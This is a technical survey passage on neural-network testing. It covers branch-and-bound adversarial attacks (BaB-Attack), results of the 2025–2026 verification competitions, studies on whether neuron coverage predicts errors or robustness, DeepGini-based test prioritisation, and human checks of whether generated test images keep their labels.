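### A solver that starts from near misses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) added such an exchange in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. Their method, BaB-Attack, uses branch and bound to look for adversarial inputs instead of proofs. Croce and Hein (2018) had already searched a network's linear regions directly in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, but without these verifier bounds.

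BaB-Attack first uses PGD to collect near misses, inputs that still have the correct label but only by a small margin. It then runs two searches at once. One runs on a graphics card and works downward from the whole budget, fixing eight ReLUs at a time, which splits each case into 256 smaller ones. BaB-Attack discards those with positive bounds and samples from the rest with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 · bound), so a case with a bound of −20 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with −10. It searches a few cases deeply because an adversarial input has one complete activation pattern, whereas an ordinary verifier usually splits the case with the worst bound and so spreads its effort over many cases.

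The method passes the most promising cases to a mixed-integer solver while some ReLUs are still unfixed. It also fixes any ReLU that has the same state in every near miss, to make the solver's problems smaller.

The other search starts from a single near miss. It keeps most of that input's activation pattern, and the solver looks for a better setting of the ReLUs whose states differ among the near misses. If the result still isn't a flip, it joins the collection of near misses and can guide later searches. A fuzzer and a concolic tester exchange seeds in much the same way.

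Zhang and colleagues tested six networks in detail. Judging from their layer sizes, these networks had between about 50,000 and 215,000 parameters. For each network, they took all 10,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked the correctly classified ones with AutoAttack and two kinds of PGD, each with 500 random starts of 1,000 steps. They then removed every image that α,β-CROWN could prove robust. On the remaining images, they ran BaB-Attack and a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, each for up to an hour per image.

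| Network | Budget | Flipped by ordinary attacks | Still undecided | Flipped by general solver | Flipped by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 47 | 20 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 616 | 20 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 151 | 3 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 265 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

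The solver finds adversarial inputs that strong attacks miss, but not many. BaB-Attack flipped 88 of the 3,200 undecided images, or 2.75%. The ordinary attacks had already flipped 13,430 images, so the solver added less than 1%. The gain was largest on the smallest network, where the solver settled 20 of 47 undecided images. Almost all the undecided images on the other networks stayed undecided, and nobody knows how many of them have adversarial inputs.

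BaB-Attack's successes took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the network, compared with 66 to 2,210 seconds for the general solver. Zhang and colleagues also tried six further attacks on the undecided images, including AutoAttack with stronger settings. Together these had at most 11 successes. But they averaged at most about 12 seconds per image, so the experiment doesn't show what gradient search could find in an hour. Running PGD for longer might not help much, since hundreds of random starts had already failed on every image. Zhang and colleagues also found that restarting PGD from the near misses didn't help.

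On MNIST B, most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of search. The downward search alone flipped 6 images, adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and the complete method flipped 32. Gradient search had reached inputs close to a boundary, and where PGD had stopped making progress, the solver could change a group of ReLUs together.

For some networks, no stronger attack is needed. Two of the eight networks that Zhang and colleagues started with had been trained in a way that makes networks easier to verify. Ordinary attacks and the verifier together settled every image for one of these networks and all but one image for the other.

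### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on machines of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool can verify the property or falsify it with an input that violates it. For an image classifier, that is usually an input within the budget that flips the label, but other instances concern aircraft controllers, power grids and databases.

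α,β-CROWN won. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, falsifying 1,182 and verifying 1,982. That leaves 209 without a correct answer. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

A simpler entrant, SuperSimple, gives some idea of how much the more elaborate methods add. It runs PGD, then computes bounds with two methods in turn, the second tighter than the first. If neither proves the property, it stops without splitting any ReLUs. Ladner and colleagues report results for SuperSimple and the winner on 16 sets of instances.

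| Instances | Falsified by SuperSimple | Falsified by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet images | 35 | 38 |
| CORA (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 images) | 126 | 127 |
| Networks trained to be verifiable (CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet) | 11 | 11 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 38 | 47 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles written as networks) | 34 | 50 |
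| SoundnessBench (planted flips) | 0 | 45 |
| Eight other sets | 68 | 74 |
| Total | 1,007 | 1,087 |

On the four sets of ordinary image classifiers at the top of the table, SuperSimple found 205 flips and α,β-CROWN found 209. Most of α,β-CROWN's overall lead comes from SoundnessBench. The tool's developers proposed this benchmark and designed its flips to resist PGD. SoundnessBench shows that a tool can find inputs that PGD misses, but not how often such inputs occur in networks not trained to hide them.

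The remaining 35 extra successes needn't have come from a solver either. SobolBox, which treats each network as a black box and searches by sampling and numerical optimisation, falsified 49 of the SAT ReLU instances and 42 of the ACAS Xu ones, more than SuperSimple on both. Another search method can therefore succeed where a basic version of PGD fails. The competition also counted 14 of SuperSimple's SAT ReLU answers as incorrect, so faulty answers may explain part of the gap on that benchmark.

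The results also don't show which stage of α,β-CROWN found each input. Zhang notes in the slides for *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* that BaB-Attack is now part of α,β-CROWN, but the verifier also has other attacks. Separate counts for each stage would show how many of the 80 extra inputs came from gradient search, how many from the bounds and how many from a solver.

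### How large can the networks be?

As with PyCT, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of which networks verifiers can handle. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 instances for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters in this version, but some of those instances change only a single pixel. It solved 337 of 400 instances for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ResNets, which have between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, but the proposers had left out images that were easy to verify.

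The competition's two small CIFAR-10 transformers were harder to verify, with at most 76,000 parameters and a perturbation budget of 1/255. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the 200 instances and left 77 unsolved, more than on any other set. A tester would probably not find adversarial inputs for these 77 easily, because the proposers had already removed the images that PGD could flip within 100 steps and 1,000 random starts.

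ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported verifying all 200. No other tool found a flip that contradicted this, but the set is a weak test for false proofs because the easy flips had been removed. Zhou and colleagues note that another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on these Transformers in 2023, a result that turned out to be unsound.

### The cost, and where it leaves concolic testers

A gradient attack often takes seconds, while branch and bound can take minutes or hours. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's proposers, had run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 images from six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 images, or 5%, and on 14% for the worst network. The timeouts alone add up to about 35 days of computing. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend BaB-Attack only for images on which faster attacks have failed, which agrees with Kong and colleagues'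 rule for when to call a solver.

No one has yet shown that concolic testers can compete at this stage. Zhang and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison, and none of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition is described as one, although ACT includes a fuzzer. A fair test would run a concolic tester and BaB-Attack on the images for which AutoAttack and repeated PGD find no adversarial example, with the same hardware and time limit. VNN-COMP could also serve as a fair test, since it awards as many points for a valid counterexample as for a proof and deducts none for an unsolved instance.

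PyCT would do poorly in such a test because it can vary only a few input values before its formulas become too large. DeepConcolic can change every pixel, but its linear program fixes the activation states of ReLUs in earlier layers and doesn't require the label to change. Its developers could add that requirement, start from inputs where PGD almost succeeded, and allow changes to the ReLU states that differ among those inputs. If it also used verifier bounds to discard cases that can't contain an adversarial input, the tool would work much like BaB-Attack, and its search would no longer use neuron coverage.

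## Does a test suite's coverage predict faults or robustness?

Tools such as BaB-Attack can search for adversarial inputs without measuring neuron coverage, but developers may still want a coverage score to judge the tests they already have. They may assume that a suite covering 80% of a network's neurons will reveal more errors than one covering 60%. They may also assume that if the same suite is run on two networks, the network with the higher coverage is harder to fool. Researchers have tested these assumptions by correlating coverage with errors or with robustness, and their results depend a good deal on what each study held constant.

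### Errors on ordinary images

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) compared test sets of natural images, which nobody had altered to cause an error. The sets were the same size but contained different shares of misclassified images. According to Xie and colleagues, who later devised neuron path coverage, the coverage scores did not reliably separate the sets with many errors from the sets with few. The design is good because the sets differed in how many errors they contained, and suite size can't explain the result.

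According to Pavlitskaya and colleagues, Li and colleagues' explanation is that structural criteria, which count neurons or ranges of neuron outputs, may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. Adversarial inputs lie close to many ordinary images, so a range that the tests have already covered probably also contains some adversarial inputs. Natural errors are rare, so most ranges contain none. LeNet-5, for instance, can classify MNIST with 98.68% accuracy, which leaves 132 errors among 10,000 test images. If k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into 10,000 sections, these errors can fall into at most 132 of each neuron's sections, or 1.3%. Correctly classified images may fall into the same sections, so the network will usually classify a test that covers a new section correctly.

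### Suites of equal size

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage whatever they contain, so the rise in coverage that Ma and colleagues saw after adding attack images was hard to interpret. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, controlled for suite size on ResNet-20. A set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 attack images raised this to 63.83%, but adding another 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

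In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used nine networks that classify images, recognise spoken words or steer cars. They altered the test inputs with one to four attacks per network, giving 29 combinations of network and attack. For each combination, they drew 500 suites of the same size, each with a random share of altered inputs, from none to all. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and this share. The correlation is 1 if both measures rank the suites in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call a correlation of at least 0.4 moderate. They also drew suites of only unaltered inputs and correlated coverage with the share that the network got wrong.

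| Criterion | Correlation with share of altered inputs | Moderate or stronger positive results | Correlation with errors, ordinary inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.86 to 0.34 | 0 of 29 | −0.07 to 0.18 |
| Top-k | −0.98 to 0.53 | 2 of 29 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| K-multisection | −0.99 to 0.58 | 1 of 29 | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| Neuron boundary | −0.67 to 0.79 | 3 of 29 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
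| Strong neuron activation | −0.65 to 0.81 | 5 of 29 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Surprise, likelihood version | −0.25 to 0.99 | 13 of 29 | −0.21 to 0.12 |
| Surprise, distance version | −0.74 to 0.78 | 5 of 25 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

These figures are for suites of 1,000 inputs. Suites of 100 and 500 gave similar results.

Neuron coverage never reached a moderate positive correlation. On one steering network, suites with more images under altered lighting had much lower neuron coverage (a correlation of −0.86). Strong neuron activation coverage did best among the structural criteria, but its correlation depended on the attack. On ResNet-20, it was 0.72 for FGSM and between 0.06 and 0.14 for the other three attacks. Chen and colleagues point out that FGSM does not minimize its changes, so it more easily pushes neurons beyond the range of outputs seen in training. The score reflects how far an attack disturbs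 the neurons, so an attack that causes the same wrong label with a smaller disturbance may hardly raise it, even though small changes are the ones that matter to a tester looking for adversarial inputs.

### The case for surprise coverage

The likelihood version of surprise coverage, which compares tests with the training data, has the best results in the table. Its correlation was moderate or stronger on five of the nine networks and reached 0.99 on the two steering networks. Since every suite had the same number of inputs, suite size can't explain these correlations. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing tests with the training data is more promising than counting the neurons the tests reach. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) published a journal version of the study, *Revisiting deep neural network test coverage from the test effectiveness perspective*.

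Surprise coverage did much worse on harder image sets. For the two ImageNet classifiers, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.19, and for the CIFAR-100 classifier they were all negative. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the method compares an input with training images of the class the network predicts. A network with low accuracy often misclassifies ordinary images too, so these also look surprising and the altered ones no longer stand out. The problem was different on a CIFAR-10 classifier, where many altered images were more surprising than the ordinary ones but had similar surprise values, so they fell into a few buckets and added little coverage.

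The result also depends on a setting that a developer would have trouble choosing. This setting, the upper limit on surprise, is meant to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a photograph of an apple in a test of a traffic sign classifier. Chen and colleagues first set the limit at the largest value among all their test inputs, which excluded nothing, and then lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth. On MNIST, correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. On ResNet-20, correlations between 0.54 and 0.71 fell to about −0.85. This is probably because altered images were among the most surprising inputs, and inputs beyond the limit don't count toward coverage. A suite with many altered images therefore lost coverage.

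With ordinary inputs only, no criterion had a correlation above 0.20, and 45 of the 61 results were not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of natural errors, but that can't fully explain it, because their ImageNet classifiers misclassified about a third of the images and the correlations were no better. Random sampling is probably the larger problem. If a network misclassifies 35% of all images, about 95% of random suites of 1,000 images will have an error rate between 32% and 38%. With so little variation, a real link between errors and coverage would be hard to detect, so the weak correlations in the last column are not strong evidence against coverage. Li and colleagues tested natural errors better by deliberately making the error rates differ, and they found no link for the structural criteria either.

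### The mix of classes

Suites of the same size can still differ in their mix of classes. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of cats and 10% of birds, and cats activate a wider range of neurons. A suite of 900 cats and 100 birds will contain about 19 errors, while a suite of 100 cats and 900 birds will contain about 91. The suite with more cats will probably have higher coverage, so across many such suites, higher coverage would appear to predict fewer errors. If birds activated the wider range instead, higher coverage would appear to predict more errors. Either way, the correlation would come from the mix of classes, and coverage would not help identify which cats or birds the network gets wrong. A study can avoid this by using the same number of images from each class in every suite.

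Coverage might be useful as a measure of variety even if it doesn't predict errors. The evidence depends on the criterion and on how the researchers made the suites. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that attacks designed to raise neuron coverage tended to make the predicted classes less evenly spread. But for neuron path coverage, Xie and colleagues report that suites whose predictions are biased towards a few classes have lower coverage. A developer who only wants to check this kind of variety can count the predicted labels, which doesn't require access to the neurons. A coverage criterion would have to detect variety within a class to be worth the extra work.

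### One suite and many networks

Unlike the studies so far, which kept the network fixed and changed the tests, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared different networks on the same tests in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families of designs, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They then retrained each one three times, adding inputs from a different attack each time, which gave 100 networks. For every network, they measured coverage on the original test set of its dataset.

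Dong and colleagues measured robustness mainly with the CLEVER score, which estimates how far an input must move before its label can change. A higher score means a more robust network. The score is a statistical estimate, unlike a verifier's proof, and takes a lot of computing. For the GoogLeNet family, they calculated it on only 50 images per network. They also calculated an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how steeply the outputs can change.

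Neuron coverage had Kendall correlations of between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER score and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Without ties, a value of −0.16 means that the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in 58% of pairs, and −0.29 means that this happens in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The only positive correlation was a weak one for strong neuron activation coverage on CIFAR-10. The networks whose test sets gained the most coverage from attack images did not gain the most robustness from retraining.

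The negative correlation is too weak to suggest that high coverage is a bad sign. The networks also provide fewer independent results than their number implies, because the 56 MNIST networks are 14 designs in four versions each. Dong and colleagues also found that some correlations changed with the design, and those for the GoogLeNet family were often opposite to those for the others.

There is also little reason to expect a positive correlation. Testing doesn't change a network, so it makes the network more robust only if someone acts on the results. Coverage also depends on how the network is built. If a developer added 100 neurons that never switch on, neuron coverage would fall while every prediction stayed the same. The study is therefore good evidence that coverage on a standard test set can't replace a robustness score. It provides much less evidence about whether a developer with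 one network should prefer the test suite with higher coverage.

Dong and colleagues also found that neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and both surprise measures tended to rise and fall together. High scores on neuron, k-multisection and top-k coverage are therefore weaker evidence than three independent scores would be. Neuron boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage had a medium or strong correlation, as expected, since the latter counts half of the former's requirements. These two had no correlation, or a weak negative one, with the other criteria.

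### Comparing tests with the training data

In the study by Li and colleagues, the structural criteria failed to separate test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors. Xie and colleagues report that neuron path coverage does separate such sets. They were evaluating their own method, so a replication by another group would make the result more convincing.

Path coverage and the likelihood version of surprise coverage may do better because they compare an input with training data from the class that the network predicts. If a network labels a bird as a cat, these methods compare the bird with cats, and the network's neuron outputs may look unusual for a cat. Neuron coverage ignores the predicted class, so it treats those outputs the same way whether the label is right or wrong.

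A tester can also compare test data with training data directly, without measuring neurons. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) measures which combinations of values occur in one dataset but not in another. Suppose the training images for a steering network show dry roads by day, wet roads by day and dry roads at night. A test image of a wet road at night counts as a difference because the combination is new, even though each condition has appeared in training. The paper says that its results "clearly falsify" the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues on natural inputs. But Li and colleagues tested neuron coverage, and the paper allows that their criticism may hold for criteria such as those in DeepGauge. The two findings are compatible, since the match between test data and training data may help to predict errors even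 if the number of neurons reached does not.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) objects that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. High coverage implies that the tests exercise many of the features the network learned in training. But a network that has never seen a road at night may have no neurons that respond specifically to night scenes, so a test set of daytime photographs could reach full coverage without revealing the gap. Better coverage criteria wouldn't solve this, because the neurons only contain what the network learned. Comparing test inputs with the training data would at least flag a night photograph as unusual if the tester had one, but it can't reveal a gap that both datasets share.

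The more recent *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) is somewhat more favorable to neuron coverage. It found that some common criteria are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is. However, a separate analysis of whether the scores stay constant found that they were not robust enough. A comprehensive test set is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't necessarily reveal many errors.

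### Choosing which tests to label

Developers often have far more inputs than they can check. A deployed classifier may process millions of images, and a person has to label each one to tell whether the network got it wrong. Feng and colleagues note that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A developer with a limited budget would like to label the misclassified images first. It should be possible to order inputs by how much they cover, so a practical test of coverage is whether that order puts the misclassified images first.

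A developer can use coverage in two simple ways to decide which test inputs to label first. One is to rank inputs by their individual coverage, from highest to lowest. The other is to repeatedly choose the input that adds the most new coverage. The second method soon stops working because a few inputs reach the maximum score, and it then gives no reason to label one remaining input before another. With LeNet-5 and the 10,000 MNIST test images, Feng and colleagues found that 22 images were enough to reach the whole set's neuron coverage of 84% at a threshold of 0.75. At a threshold of zero, a single image activated every neuron. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) similarly reports full neuron coverage of LeNet-1 with two test inputs.

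DeepGini, the alternative from Feng and colleagues, ignores the inner neurons and uses only the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. If these are p₁ to p_N, the score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

This is the probability that two classes drawn at random, using the network's own probabilities, would differ. It is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. In an example from Feng and colleagues, four inputs have these outputs:

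| Input | Class probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.34 |

The developer labels D first and B last.

To compare orderings, researchers use the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. With n inputs, of which k are misclassified and stand at positions o₁ to o_k in the order,

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k)/(kn) + 1/(2n).

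If two of ten inputs are misclassified and come first and third, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 85%. If they come eighth and tenth, it is 15%. A random order averages 50%. Even a perfect order scores below 100% when errors are common, for example 85% if the network gets 30% of the inputs wrong.

On the MNIST test images, Feng and colleagues gave DeepGini a score of 0.984, rescaled so that a perfect order scores 1. The best coverage-based ordering, which used surprise coverage, scored 0.658. DeepGini took less than half a second, while k-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections took more than nine hours. Their score of 0.023 for top-k coverage looks wrong. It would mean that nearly all the errors came at the very end, but top-k coverage reaches its maximum after fewer than 100 images, and if the rest follow in random order, the score should be about 0.5. The software may have put tied images in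 a non-random order.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with their own code and got 49.75% for top-k coverage on MNIST. They compared DeepGini with 38 other orderings on four datasets, and trained 100 networks for each dataset so that the results wouldn't depend on chance during training. One dataset was IMDb, a collection of film reviews, which they classified with a Transformer.

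Feng and colleagues had added adversarial inputs, which favour DeepGini because an attack that stops as soon as the label flips might leave the wrong class with a probability of 0.51 and the right one with 0.48, and DeepGini would rank such an input near the front. Weiss and Tonella instead corrupted images with noise, blur and similar changes, and the reviews with typing errors and badly chosen words. The table gives APFD in per cent, first for ordinary inputs and then for ordinary and corrupted inputs together. For the coverage criteria, inputs with the highest coverage come first.

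| Ordering | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 |
| Neuron boundary | 54.0 / 44.5 | 38.7 / 45.5 | 49.2 / 50.8 | 60.1 / 54.0 |
| Strong neuron activation | 51.3 / 70.4 | 49.7 / 59.6 | 50.3 / 49.9 | 51.3 / 50.0 |
| Surprise, by distance | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
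| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Highest class probability, lowest first | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

DeepGini beat every coverage criterion on every dataset, with or without corrupted inputs. Most orderings by neuron-based coverage were close to random. Strong neuron activation coverage was an exception on MNIST with corrupted images, where it did slightly better than surprise. Corruption probably pushes some neurons beyond their training range, as FGSM does. Distance-based surprise was consistently better than random, and it nearly matched DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images. But it took 17 minutes to order the MNIST images, while DeepGini took about a second.

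DeepGini's formula does not matter much, since starting with the inputs whose highest class probability is lowest worked just as well. With two classes, as on IMDb, the two methods always give the same order, because both scores depend only on how far the larger probability is above one half.

On IMDb, neuron coverage had an APFD of 26.5%, far worse than random, which means that reviews with higher coverage tended to be misclassified less often. Reversing the order gives an APFD of 73.5%, so labelling the reviews with the lowest neuron coverage first would have worked as well as DeepGini. Perhaps confident predictions come with stronger neuron outputs, which would put more neurons above the threshold. Reversing the order on CIFAR-10 would give only about 51%, so a developer couldn't apply this as a rule to other networks.

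The two-neuron network from the earlier sections shows why uncertainty can reveal a label flip that coverage misses. The closer the network's score s is to zero, the less certain the classification. The label flip at (0.76, 0.46) added nothing to pattern-based coverage, but its s of −0.04 is closer to zero than the score of any of the four tests that together covered every pattern. A developer who ranked all five inputs from most to least uncertain would check the label flip first.

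But uncertainty scores have a serious weakness, because they rank confident errors last. At (0.9, 0.8), s is −1.2 and the network is much more confident in class B. If the correct class is A, a developer checking inputs in ranked order may run out of time before reaching this one. An uncertainty score also applies to only one input, so it doesn't show what the suite as a whole has left out. Surprise measures may be better at finding inputs unlike the training data. When Weiss and Tonella chose inputs for retraining rather than to find errors, two surprise measures clearly beat DeepGini on the corrupted reviews.

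### Errors are not the same as faults

Weiss and Tonella count every misclassified input as a separate fault, and many of the correlation studies also count errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* calls such comparisons highly misleading because many inputs usually fail for the same reason. Suppose a digit classifier mistakes sevens with a crossbar for twos. A suite with 40 of these sevens contains 40 errors, while a suite with one example each of ten different confusions contains ten. The second suite is more useful to a developer diagnosing the classifier, but it would score lower in a study that counts errors.

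The paper therefore clusters misclassified inputs and treats each cluster as an approximate fault with a common cause. It then compares the number of faults with coverage and with the diversity of the test inputs. Counting faults is closer to what a coverage criterion is supposed to measure, since covering something new should help most with finding a new kind of failure. It would also be a harder test for DeepGini, which can get a high APFD by ranking 40 nearly identical sevens first. However, the number of clusters depends on the clustering method, and two images in the same cluster may fail for different reasons.

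## Are the inputs found real failures?

A crash found by a fuzzer is itself a failure, but a change in a network's predicted label is a failure only if the correct label stayed the same. If a tester alters a photograph of a cat until the network answers "dog", the network has made a mistake only if people would still see a cat. Guo and colleagues define an error as a difference between the network's output and the expected one, but nobody has recorded the expected output for an image that the tester has just made, a difficulty that software testers call the oracle problem.

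Programs can also reject meaningless input. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function that raises an exception for a negative number. An animal-picture classifier has no such check, so it names an animal even when the picture shows a car.

Some failures can be recognised without a label, such as the NaN values that Odena and Goodfellow searched for, which are wrong for any image. A person could check every new image for misclassification, but a fuzzer produces thousands, and Pei and colleagues note that even experts have difficulty labelling a large dataset efficiently. Testers therefore use a rule instead. They may judge an image by its distance to a labelled image, as DeepConcolic does, by whether several networks agree on it, or by assuming that the mutation did not change its correct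 label.

### Distance to a labelled image

The distance rule assumes that a small change can't alter what an image shows. A common limit on MNIST is an L-infinity distance of 0.3 of the brightness range, which the evaluations of DeepConcolic and BaB-Attack both used. A change of 0.3 can turn black into dark grey and white into light grey. With a limit of 0.5, a tester could turn every digit into the same grey square, and no network could label them all correctly.

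*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a limit of 0.3 is small enough to keep a digit's label from changing. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them chose the same new one.

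| L-infinity limit | Label changed, altered by program | Label changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Poor handwriting doesn't explain these results, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. Limiting the number of altered pixels was no safer. A separate attack changed the label of 55 out of 100 digits by altering 26 pixels on average, while DeepConcolic's evaluation accepted up to 100 altered pixels.

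The result from Tramèr and colleagues shows that the limit of 0.3 allows images whose correct label has changed. They were trying to change the digit, though, so 21% is not the share of false failures that a fuzzer or solver would produce. The distance rule misjudges such images. For example, if an altered 3 now looks like a 5 to people, the rule wrongly counts an answer of 5 as an error and an answer of 3 as a sign of robustness.

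A verifier can even prove that a network keeps a label when the label should change. One network provably kept the original, correct label for at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On digits edited by hand within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time.

A smaller limit would exclude more of these images, but it would also exclude many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that there is no easy replacement for the distance measure, because one that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve the classification problem. A program could then label any image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

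### Disagreements and harmless mutations

DeepXplore's rule that a disagreement between networks exposes an error holds only if the image has a right answer. If a tester has brightened a digit until the image is almost white, a disagreement is not evidence of an error. The rule also misses any mistake that all the networks share, which is a risk if the networks were trained on the same data. Comparing a network with its quantised copy is simpler, because a developer who wants the copy to behave like the original can treat any disagreement as a failure.

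Xie and colleagues limit DeepHunter's mutations to preserve the label, but a limit that is safe for one image may be too loose for another. For example, an amount of darkening that is harmless in a street photograph taken at noon may hide the pedestrian in one taken at dusk. The tens of thousands of errors that DeepHunter found are changes in the predicted label, counted as errors on the assumption that the true label stayed the same. We can't tell from their number alone how many a person would confirm.

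### What people see in the generated images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to check such images. They ran five test generators on classifiers for MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet and kept only images that the classifier labelled differently from the seed. All the seeds showed a 5, or a pizza for ImageNet. Two people from a pool of 220 judged each image and could answer that it showed no digit or no real object. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed.

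DeepXplore, adapted for this comparison to test a single network, and DLFuzz both alter pixels and try to raise neuron coverage. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model, a network that produces new images from a list of numbers. DeepJanus describes a digit as a set of curves and bends them. In the table, an image is valid if people recognised a digit in it, and the second column of each pair gives the share of valid images that still showed the seed's digit.

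| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

Most images were valid, but many no longer showed a 5. On SVHN, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers, but fewer than one in ten still showed the original digit, so the network's new answer may have been correct. On ImageNet, at least 83% of each generator's valid images kept their label, but each generator produced only 20 images.

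The SVHN figures may overstate the problem. DLFuzz changes the pixels only slightly, so it would be surprising if it had turned half the fives into other digits. SVHN pictures are small and blurred, and some contain parts of neighbouring digits. The two judges disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of the SVHN images. Riccio and Tonella don't report how often people recognised the unaltered seeds, so some of the lost labels may come from pictures that were hard to read from the start.

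Software can't yet do this check reliably. Riccio and Tonella tested two automated validators, which learn to reconstruct the training images and reject any new image they reconstruct badly. The validators' results matched people's judgments 78% of the time. The validators rejected many readable MNIST digits because of faint noise in the background, which is pure black in the training data. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including images in which people saw no real object. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed. One of them comes from the 2021 paper on distribution-aware testing, which listed DeepConcolic's SVHN coverage only under invalid tests. That validator agreed with people on only 46% of DeepXplore's SVHN images, so people might have accepted some of DeepConcolic's images too.

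### Many failures with one cause

A developer can learn little from a long list of genuine failures, as with the 40 crossed sevens. Yuan, Wang and Su (2024), in *See the Forest, not Trees*, therefore count the kinds of change that cause errors instead of the failing images. If brightening causes a thousand errors, they count that as one. For each of eight networks, they prepared 1,988 transformations that could cause errors on that network. Most came from generative models and altered things like the direction of a face or whether its mouth was open. The other 44 were familiar ones, such as blur, rotation and snow.

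Giving the fuzzers more transformations did not produce more failing images. With coverage guidance, the number usually fell. After 10,000 mutations, the fuzzers were still producing failing images but had not found every transformation that caused errors. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the search gets trapped because it builds on earlier changes and keeps returning to the same weaknesses.

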